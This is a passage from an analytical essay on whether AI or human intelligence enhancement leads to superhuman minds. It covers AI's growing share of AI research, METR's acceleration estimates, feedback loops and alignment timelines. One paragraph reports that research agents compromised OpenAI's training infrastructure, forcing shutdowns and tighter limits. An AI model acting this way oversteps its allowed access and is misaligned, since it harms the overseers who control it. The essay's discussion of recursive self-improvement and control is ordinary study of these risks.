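| Microsoft, emergency cases | 47% | Not tested | 80% |
| Microsoft, very hard cases | 36% | Not tested | 83% |

The evidence on programming has the same gap. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. The trial did not test AI working alone, and developers now have much better tools.

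### What a person can still add

People might still contribute by checking the AI's work, supplying context, acting in the physical world and setting goals. Some of these contributions are likely to last longer than others.

Checking an AI's answers gets harder as the AI improves. A person and an AI together are more accurate than the AI alone only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce, and a better AI leaves fewer errors to correct.

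| AI's accuracy | Errors | Errors the person corrects | Right answers the person can spoil before the pair does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05% |

When an AI is 80% accurate, a fairly careless human checker is useful. At 99%, a useful checker has to spot half the AI's mistakes while leaving 199 of every 200 correct answers alone. The mistakes a 99% accurate AI still makes are also likely to be the least obvious.

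Doctors' checking falls far short of this standard. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), AI raised the accuracy of 46 doctors from 71% to 83%. When the AI was wrong and a doctor had been right, the doctor resisted the bad advice 92% of the time if it came without a supporting citation, but only 35% if it had one. Citations also raised the share of good advice that doctors accepted from 34% to 77%. At the rates for advice with citations, doctors' judgement beats always siding with the AI only if the AI is right in fewer than about 60% of the disagreements where one side is right.

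More accurate signals of an AI's doubt would help people work with it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence matched their correctness. The better the match, the more likely the person and the AI together were to beat both of their separate scores. But an AI can also use these signals to send doubtful answers to a second AI or order another test. Programs can also do much of the checking for some work, such as computer code with good tests or mathematics written for a proof checker. Human checking therefore looks temporary, although it could last a long time where nobody can easily tell whether an answer is right.

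People's advantage in knowing the context is probably a stage too. A doctor can notice that a patient looks frightened, or know that nobody at home will help with the medicine. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) quotes David Reich, the chief clinical officer of a New York health system, who points out that a tricky final diagnosis isn't necessarily typical of real clinical medicine, where outcomes are subtler and more varied. That is a good reason not to treat the scores in the table as a measure of doctors' whole value. But most of the missing context is information, and an AI that interviews patients, reads their records and watches them through a camera can get a good deal of it.

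People will be needed for physical work, such as examining patients and running experiments, for as long as robots are worse at it or more expensive. But this doesn't make a person and an AI together more intelligent than the AI alone, because a technician who follows an AI's instructions contributes skill and labour to a plan that the AI devised.

Goals are the most lasting contribution people make, because a patient's wishes still matter when the AI becomes better at medicine. Erler and Müller discuss proposals for AI advisers that would work out what a person's own values imply, or question the person about them as Socrates might. In either case, the values would come from the person. There are also legal and ethical reasons to leave some decisions to people, however well AI does on tests. But choosing an AI's goals doesn't make the person and the AI together any better at achieving them.

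### Vinge's claim

The evidence supports Vinge about the early stages. People got better at many tasks by using computers, without surgery or a theory of the brain. For some years, the strongest chess player in the world was a person working with a program.

The evidence on reaching superhuman intelligence goes against Vinge. He imagined a person with a Ph.D. and a workstation getting top marks on any written test, but AI alone now gets nearly full marks on the usual tests of medical knowledge. When the AI is weaker than the person, the pair can do moderately better than the person alone, as in the bird example. The largest gains over unaided people come from AI that already outperforms them, and adding a person then tends to lower the score. In these cases, if intelligence amplification (IA) became superhuman at all, it did so by including an AI that was already superhuman.

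Vinge expected IA to be easier because AI researchers would first have to work out what people are, but this reason has also weakened. Developers trained models on enormous amounts of human writing and got systems that outscore doctors, without needing a theory of how doctors think, which is closer to what Ashby expected.

Better partnerships could still improve IA's results, since few experiments have divided the work sensibly and the doctors in Wu's study ignored a lot of good advice. Chess suggests that such improvements would only delay the point at which AI working alone does better. The freestyle teams had excellent methods and years of practice, but the programs still overtook them. Medicine and science are much less tidy than chess, so the delay there could be much longer.

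One reply is that human-computer teams created AI. Engineers used software to design the chips, and researchers used computers to write, test and train the models. Vinge expected advances in AI and intelligence amplification (IA) to contribute to each other. On this view, IA came first and produced AI.

This is historically accurate. But people with computers have made nearly every complicated thing of the past fifty years, so on this reading IA would have won whatever happened. This reading also makes IA an early stage of developing AI rather than a separate route to superhuman minds. The reply holds as long as AI research needs people, but their share of the work is shrinking. While they are still needed, they limit the speed of the research, just as an unchanged brain limits a person with an implant.

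## Growth on the artificial route so far

Only the artificial route has already produced superhuman ability, so it is the only one where anyone can check whether such ability makes growth faster. The clearest examples come from mathematics.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the number of pairs to grow only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model proved that it can grow faster than that. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

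In October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Many practical problems, such as splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, are too hard to solve exactly, so programmers settle for approximate answers. The conjecture implies that for many of these problems, probably no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

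On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. A rotation in ordinary space moves most lines but leaves its axis in place. The problem is whether every transformation of a certain kind, in a space with infinitely many dimensions, must also keep some smaller part of the space within itself. The paper gives a transformation that doesn't. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, from Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), reports that computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

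Solving any of these problems would have made a mathematician famous, and AI systems solved all three in about seven months. But mathematics is close to the best case for AI, because programs can check a formal proof without waiting for experiments. An intelligence explosion depends on skill at making AI systems, which includes judgements such as which of ten training methods to run for a month. A model could be superhuman at proofs and still be mediocre at those judgements.

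### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to measure AI's part in their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic gathered about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then graded the tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" if it does most of a task from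 a high-level instruction while a person only supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but more than 90% of it was at least a collaboration with staff.

The rise from 1% to 26% doesn't mean that Claude did 26 times as much, because a small increase in Claude's part in a job can take it over the line for "leading" and move the whole job into the 26%. Claude was also the grader, which is an obvious weakness. A lenient grader would make both figures too high, but it would explain the rise only if it had become more lenient between the two measurements.

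OpenAI measured how often its agents succeed at tasks that researchers hand to them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers tasks up to October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents finished without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
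| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A September post with the same main title explains how OpenAI first produced such figures. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. The company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The November comparison uses an updated version of this method.

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Researchers who trust agents more may give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement, but they may also have learned which jobs agents are good at, which would exaggerate it. The success rate ranges from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In September OpenAI reported that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote, and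 that people still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

### From tasks to speed

Neither company's percentage measures speed. Suppose a researcher hands over 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, or 300 hours in all. The researcher spends half an hour checking each result and redoes every failure from scratch.

| Agents' success rate | Checking | Redoing failures | Total | Speed-up |
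|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 50 hours | 231 hours | 281 hours | 1.07 |
| 46% | 50 hours | 162 hours | 212 hours | 1.4 |
| 90% | 50 hours | 30 hours | 80 hours | 3.8 |

Doubling the success rate from 23% to 46% makes the researcher only about a third faster, and only on the tasks the researcher hands over. If those make up half of the job, a 46% success rate speeds up the whole job by a factor of only about 1.2. The example also leaves out a benefit of the agents, which is that they can attempt many tasks nobody would otherwise have had time for.

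Counting code is even less reliable. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), but nobody suggests that the company's models improve 45 times as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR has argued that research speeds up much less than code output does, because other work becomes the bottleneck. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research. Faster coding lets researchers test more ideas without improving the ideas themselves.

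In OpenAI's November report, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, and people often misjudge what they would really give up, but the researchers were at least comparing AI with something whose value they know.

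### An outside estimate of the speed-up

The best independent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use.

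The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would surprise it |
| The index, with Anthropic's models only | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The index, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

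METR gives two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than other developers do. The second explanation would make 1.9 the better guide to real ability. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, so it was partly catching up.

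A new method introduced by people can also double the pace of progress without AI speeding up its own development. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had already begun to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability had accelerated, and that reasoning models brought both a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep.

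METR considered how much AI had contributed to the recent acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled, this guess implies that without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old rate. But METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

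Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. There are still some reasons to trust the conclusion. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz says the acceleration was hard to see from outside because the public models alone could be read as one sudden step followed by the old rate of progress, a pattern the unreleased models don't fit.

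Anthropic's own estimate was similar. It said in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version of that document to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

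### Why researchers must speed up more than progress

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it has probably made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps:

1. Models improve because developers use more computing and because they find better algorithms. If algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress, and growth in computing hasn't changed, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
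2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, then with a fixed supply of computing, progress rises with the square root of the work. Making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months the researchers need to be faster still. Cotra's estimate is about ten times.

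Cotra means that each researcher works ten times as fast, not that there are ten times as many of them.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if researchers worked five times as fast. It disputes Anthropic's earlier claim that doubling progress would take roughly a 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times what the company was then seeing.

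Anthropic's staff have guessed in informal polls that AI makes them up to 12 times as productive, close to Cotra's figure. METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered without much thought. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the way it framed the questions. The polls may match Cotra's calculation only by coincidence, especially since the OpenAI researchers' choice implies a gain of only 1.7.

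Cotra's second step would apply to enhanced people too. A laboratory whose enhanced staff thought ten times as fast would still have to wait for the same experiments to run on the same computers. By this calculation, its algorithms would improve only about three times as fast, since the square root of ten is 3.2. The advantage of AIs over enhanced human researchers is that more of them can be put to work within a month.

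### Whether the acceleration will continue

Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a similar extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, who projected from Anthropic's measurements that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

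Progress can also double and then stop accelerating. By the estimates of Cunningham and colleagues, the software loop has about 0.6 times the strength it would need to sustain an acceleration (9% compared with 15%). Each gain in capability then leads to a further gain about 0.6 times as large, and that one to another 0.6 times as large again:

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.22 + … = 2.5

A loop of this strength would eventually make progress two and a half times as fast as it would be without AI's help, and then hold it there. A strength of only 0.5 would be enough for a doubling. METR's result therefore fits a loop that is strong but still below 1, the level above which progress would keep speeding up. It also fits the early stages of a loop that has since passed 1, because the effects take time to build up.

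The strength may well be rising. Agents that succeed at 46% of tasks can still improve a lot, and the example of the researcher with 100 tasks suggests that the largest gains come when few failures are left to redo. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". If those parts turn out to be much harder to automate, they will determine how fast progress is.

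### The wider economy

Runaway growth would presumably show up in the economy eventually. Robin Hanson describes economic history as a series of growth modes, each with its own typical doubling time. The table converts these doubling times into yearly growth rates.

| Mode | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Farming | About 900 years | 0.08% |
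| Industry | About 15 years | 4.7% |
| Possible next mode | A quarter of a year or less | 1,500% or more |

The last row is extrapolated from the two earlier transitions. Farming made the economy grow about 280 times as fast as before, and industry then made it grow 60 times as fast as it had under farming. A further 60-fold increase would make the economy double in three months, and a 280-fold increase would make it double in about 20 days. Two transitions are very little evidence for a third, and they don't show that AI would cause it. But a change on this scale would be unmistakable.

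The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). That is fast for a rich country, but at that rate output would take more than 16 years to double. Output grew about 1% over the three months, but would have at least doubled in Hanson's next growth mode.

Productivity is a better test than total output, because smarter tools should let people produce more per hour. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour rose 2.1% in a year, at the low end of its range of growth rates over the past two years. At that rate, output per hour would double in 33 years.

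Part of the growth in output comes from building AI rather than using it. *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, by the economist Jason Furman (2026), estimates that building data centres has so far raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small for such a large investment boom because most of the money is spent on imports. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

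The AI companies themselves have grown much faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. He points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share rose. If one company starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10% and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays constant.

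Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep growing as fast once it made up most of the total. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports growth of about 47% over the previous quarter. If that rate continued for a year, growth would be 4.7-fold, less than half the earlier rate.

The wider economy so far shows no sign of a new growth mode. This isn't strong evidence against a feedback loop in AI research, which employs very few people. If AI doubled the productivity of an industry that makes up 1% of the economy, total output would rise by about 1%, and only once. A loop could run inside a few laboratories for some time before it made much difference to national statistics. How long that took would depend on the obstacles to turning better minds into more output.

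### What slows growth on both routes

Cleverer researchers would still have to wait for many things, and most of these would delay enhanced people as well as AI.

| Bottleneck | On the AI route | On the enhanced-human route |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Limits experiments and the number of AI researchers | Limits experiments that need computers, but not the number of people |
| Experiments that take time | A year-long trial takes a year | The same |
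| Construction | Delays new products and new AI researchers, which need chips and power | Delays new products |
| Regulation and safety | Delays new products; developers may also have to restrict the AI itself | Delays new products and each new method of enhancement |
| Tasks that stay slow | Limit growth until machines can do them | Limit growth for as long as people do them |

The laboratories mention computing power more than any other bottleneck. OpenAI expects it to become more important as other bottlenecks ease, and its researchers run more experiments than before partly because the company has more computers. Artificial researchers run on chips that could otherwise run their experiments, whereas enhanced people would leave all of a laboratory's computers free for experiments. With today's numbers, that advantage is real but small compared with the disadvantage of waiting 25 years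 for each new enhanced researcher.

Experiments delay both routes equally. Better minds on either route could run fewer failed trials by choosing drugs that are more likely to work, or could find an early sign in the blood that predicts a trial's result.

The growth of AI depends partly on construction. A software improvement can spread in a day, but a tenfold increase in the number of artificial minds requires either much more efficient software or many more chips, along with factories to make the chips and power stations to run them. An enhanced population needs clinics and schools, but none of this infrastructure.

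Safety measures can slow AI research directly. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it placed further limits on its Astra models because early evidence suggested that they might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the computing assigned to Astra models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the difference as researchers moved to work that the rules still allowed. A restriction on one model therefore delays that model without slowing research as a whole very much. A rule about enhancement, such as a ban on editing embryos, could close most of the enhancement route at once.

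Tasks that stay slow could affect overall growth more than all the others. Suppose that better minds make half of the economy grow by 50% a year, while the other half, including nursing and house repairs, grows by 1%. If people keep spending half of their money on each, the combined growth rate is about 23%. If they want the two in fixed proportions, growth falls towards 1%, because extra output from the fast half is of no use without more from the slow half. The real economy is somewhere in between, and no one knows where.

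On the artificial route, capable robots would eventually let factories expand the supply of nursing and house repairs by making more machines, as in Hanson's economy of emulations. Enhancement could make a nurse better at the job, but it would not create more nurses. An enhanced population could escape this limit by designing the robots, but the growth that followed would then come from machines.

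### Claims that the singularity has begun

In 2026 both Sam Altman and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the singularity had begun. Altman had come close to saying this in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and described the help AI gives to AI researchers as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement".

They may not mean runaway growth by the word. Altman also wrote in his essay that we are past the event horizon, which suggests he was using the word in the sense of unpredictability. If they do mean runaway growth, the evidence supports part of the claim. AI is superhuman at some kinds of mathematics and does a growing share of the research that improves AI, which has probably sped up that research. But people still direct the research, AI isn't superhuman at every part of it, and one doubling of the pace isn't yet runaway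 growth.

Altman and Clark know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, which is a reason to take them seriously. But their companies benefit when investors believe that AI is about to transform everything, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coordinated slowdown. The companies' measurements are better evidence than either man's choice of words, and they show that people still play a large part in the loop.

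Those who say a soft takeoff has begun may still be right. Vinge expected that people might argue about when one began, and its first year could look much like 2026, so the claim that it has begun is mostly a forecast. If the loop is too weak to sustain itself, Anthropic's progress should settle at two or three times its old pace. If the loop is strong enough, the pace should double again, and the next doubling should take less time than the last.

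## Whether people should be enhanced before superhuman AI is built

If AI is starting to speed up its own development, it may matter a great deal whether enhanced people or superhuman AI comes first. Some writers who fear that superhuman AI could kill everyone want the enhanced people first. They make four claims:

1. Superhuman AI is dangerous until somebody solves the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI reliably pursue goals that are good for people.
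2. Enhanced people would start with human values, so creating them doesn't raise the same problem.
3. They would be better than we are at making AI safe.
4. There is time for them to grow up and do the work before anyone builds superhuman AI.

### The argument's supporters

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledged that enhancement would probably bring superhuman AI sooner, because abler people would make faster progress in most fields, including AI. He still expected more competent people to handle the transition better. Developers can make AI more powerful by trial and error, but making it safe takes foresight, because there may be no chance to recover from the first serious mistake. Extra intelligence should therefore help AI safety more than AI capability. According to *Superintelligence 27*, another post from the reading group, he also thought the dangers of waiting were low compared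 with the danger of the transition itself.

Yudkowsky used to think that enhancing people before building superhuman AI wouldn't work. In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he compared enhancing the brain to scaling up a bird, and predicted that building a Boeing 747 from scratch, his analogy for AI, would be easier. Evolution didn't make the brain easy to modify, and even a change in its chemical balance can cause schizophrenia. People also need about ten years to master a field, however gifted they are. He refused to rely on a strategy that would fail catastrophically if enhancement took longer than AI. Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, quotes him doubting that any reasonable law could delay AI for very long when computers are everywhere.

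Yudkowsky now supports enhancement. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that people could solve the alignment problem in principle, but that today's researchers can't tell a real solution from one that only looks right. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who believed they knew how to turn lead into gold and couldn't tell that they didn't. Scientists usually discover such mistakes when experiments fail, but nobody may survive a failed experiment with superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice when they were fooling themselves, so that the designs they expected to work would work.

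Yudkowsky has become much less hopeful about unenhanced people solving alignment, and he now wants governments to stop AI development while others try. He doesn't seem to have become more hopeful about how soon enhancement will arrive. He and Soares call enhancement the most promising of several ways to use the time a halt would provide, though they are very uncertain that it would work.

Benson-Tilsen set out a broader case in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025). One of its arguments is the "reversal test". If making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger from AI, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then making people more intelligent would probably reduce the danger.

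Benson-Tilsen admits that this isn't a proof, and I think its first step is weaker than it looks. A world in which nobody had an IQ above 120 might not build superhuman AI for centuries, so less intelligence could well reduce the danger for a long time. The present level might also be special because laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, and a fast change could disrupt them. Benson-Tilsen raises this point too, in a companion list of objections, *HIA and X-risk part 2*.

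Benson-Tilsen's other reasons are more specific. Good results usually take more understanding than bad ones. For example, anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but only a surgeon knows where to cut and what to do next. If building beneficial AI is like surgery, greater intelligence should help people trying to do that more than people merely trying to build powerful AI. Enhanced people might also cure diseases and make society richer, which would weaken the case for gambling on AI. Cleverer leaders at AI companies might also see the danger sooner.

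### Whether enhanced people would keep human values

Yudkowsky and Soares say that people come "pre-aligned", since even the cleverest have much the same emotions and social motives as everyone else. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that superhuman minds modelled closely on the brain would avoid the alignment problem entirely. The post counts coarse simulations among these minds, even if they capture only enough of the brain's structure to behave intelligently. Including them seems far too optimistic, because a program could copy the brain's way of learning without copying whatever makes people care about one another.

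Human values may not be such a good starting point, if Vinge was right that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one with our evolved rivalry. In 2008 Yudkowsky similarly argued that designers could give an AI safety margins that the brain never evolved.

This would be a good objection if developers could choose an AI's values. But they train today's systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and nobody knows how to make sure training produces the intended goals. To build Vinge's benign creature, developers would first have to solve the alignment problem, which is the job the enhanced people are meant to do.

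Values might also drift as a mind changes. Vinge thought that a mind would have to keep growing to live indefinitely, and wondered what fellow-feeling it would have with the person it used to be once it had grown enormously. Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that the danger of insanity would increase the further someone moved from the brain's natural design.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that enhanced researchers would not have to become superintelligent, only able enough to design a superintelligence with the right goals. A child with an unusual combination of ordinary human genes would still grow up in a human body, among other people. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* considers value drift a much greater risk with brain emulation. So the objection applies mainly to runaway growth in human minds, which this plan doesn't require. But the more enhancement people need before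 they can solve alignment, the less anyone can assume about their values.

### Whether they would make AI safer

People with enhanced minds might work on making AI more powerful instead. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen separates research that scales up proven methods in huge data centres from research that looks for fundamentally new ideas. Enhancement would probably speed up the search for new ideas most, because that search depends more on brilliance than on money. It is also the hardest kind of research for governments to find and stop, because a few people with ordinary computers can do it.

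Enhancing people would not help if it sped up safety research and AI research equally. Suppose that at today's pace, solving alignment would take 40 years and building dangerous AI would take 20. If enhanced people doubled the pace of both, alignment would take 20 years and dangerous AI would take 10. The AI would still come first, and everyone would have less time to prepare. For alignment to be solved first, enhancement would have to speed up safety research by more than twice as much as AI research.

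Benson-Tilsen suspects that alignment gains most from a few extraordinarily able people, because the work is hard to divide up and offers little feedback, while AI research also gains from many people who are only somewhat more able than usual. If so, the size of the enhancement matters a lot. Today's embryo selection would add almost nobody with an IQ above 175. Iterated selection might add more, but it doesn't work yet.

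Benson-Tilsen's general reply to such worries is that if society sends its cleverest people into dangerous work, that is itself a hard problem, and solving it will take more brainpower. This may be true, but it doesn't make it safe to add the brainpower before anyone has solved the problem.

I worry more about the objection that intelligence isn't wisdom. Benson-Tilsen compares enhanced people to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. A commenter adds that millions of people already have IQs above 145, and almost none of them are trying to reduce the danger from AI. Benson-Tilsen answers that good strategic judgement requires other, rarer traits, and that people who have those traits achieve more if they are more intelligent.

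The number of people enhanced therefore matters. If 1,000 children a year gained 50 IQ points, about 48 of them would exceed 175. If one in a hundred of those also had the other traits needed, that would produce about one suitable researcher every two years. *FAQ* accepts that, for this reason, enhancement would have to reach a great many people.

Even very wise and able people could fail to control superhuman AI if the problem has no solution. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares permanent control over a system that keeps rewriting itself to a perpetual motion machine. No one has proved that such control is possible or impossible. If it is impossible, enhanced researchers could still help by showing this convincingly.

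### An enhanced few

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would offer a clearly safer path, but he concluded that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". The first enhanced people would probably be the children of rich parents. They might form a close community, and ordinary officials could struggle to understand or regulate what they did.

Yudkowsky and Soares take the risk of a power grab seriously, but think it is manageable if the people enhanced are visibly altruistic to begin with, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution. Benson-Tilsen wants general access instead, partly because choosing who may be enhanced seems impractical and wrong. If nearly everyone can use the technology, the majority can keep up with the few who would abuse it.

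These two safeguards conflict. An institution that selects its members for good character creates an elite, while open access spreads the power more widely but also lets enhanced people take jobs at AI companies. Choosing altruistic people is also difficult because the most promising methods work on embryos, and nobody can tell whether an embryo will be altruistic. An institution could choose among the adults twenty years later, but the people it rejected would already be enhanced.

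Still, AI could concentrate power much more than enhancement could. A small enhanced group would gain new members slowly and need other people's cooperation, whereas a company with superhuman AI could run as many copies as its computers allowed. Inequality is therefore a good reason to regulate enhancement, but not to choose AI over it.

Truthdig's essay argues that Yudkowsky ultimately wants "posthumans" to replace our species. It describes this as eugenics and calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence instead of a delay. Whether more capable researchers would make AI safer doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's hopes for the distant future. But people who don't want superintelligence at all have little reason to support a plan that ends with building it.

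### Testing the dates

Children conceived in 2027 will turn 25 in 2052 or 2053, though exceptionally able ones who start research at 18 could begin in about 2046. These children would have only the small gains that embryo selection offers today. In a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make much stronger genetic methods technically possible within five or ten years. The first children enhanced this way would then start work around 2060. Another commenter expects that a lightly modified generation would have to grow up safely before anyone tried larger changes, and puts the wait at roughly 50 years.

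By Todd's extrapolation, AI may do nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027, when the first of these children would still be infants. The commenter who expects a 50-year wait forecasts slower AI progress, with human-level AI in five to 20 years and superintelligence one to ten years after that. Even then, superintelligence would arrive between about 2032 and 2056, so people conceived in 2027 would be working before it arrived only if it came near the very end of that range.

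The table shows the probability that nobody will have built human-level AI by the time enhanced children turn 25, if the chance of someone building it is the same every year from 2027 on.

| Children conceived in | Turn 25 in about | 5% chance of AI each year | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, with embryo selection | 2053 | 26% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 2032, if a stronger method takes five years | 2058 | 20% | 4% | 0.1% |
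| 2037, if it takes ten years | 2063 | 16% | 2% | 0.03% |

If superhuman AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, it is as likely as not to arrive by the middle of 2040. At 10% a year that date is 2033, and at 20% it is early 2030. The children would also need years after turning 25 to do the work, so the plan is less promising than the table makes it look.

*FAQ* concedes that genetic enhancement is almost useless if human-level AI comes within 15 years, but argues that nobody should be confident it will. It says today's AI is good mainly at what people have already demonstrated in its training data, and still can't come up with new concepts. AI proofs from 2026 count against this, since a model settled the Unique Games Conjecture with a completely new construction rather than by copying a demonstration.

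*FAQ* also argues that speeding up enhancement would be worthwhile even if it would probably still come too late. Suppose enhanced people would remove the danger in 50 years, and extra funding could shorten that to 40. If AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the funding would cut the risk by about 5 percentage points, which is the chance that AI arrives between years 40 and 50. With a 10% chance each year, it would cut the risk by about 1 point.

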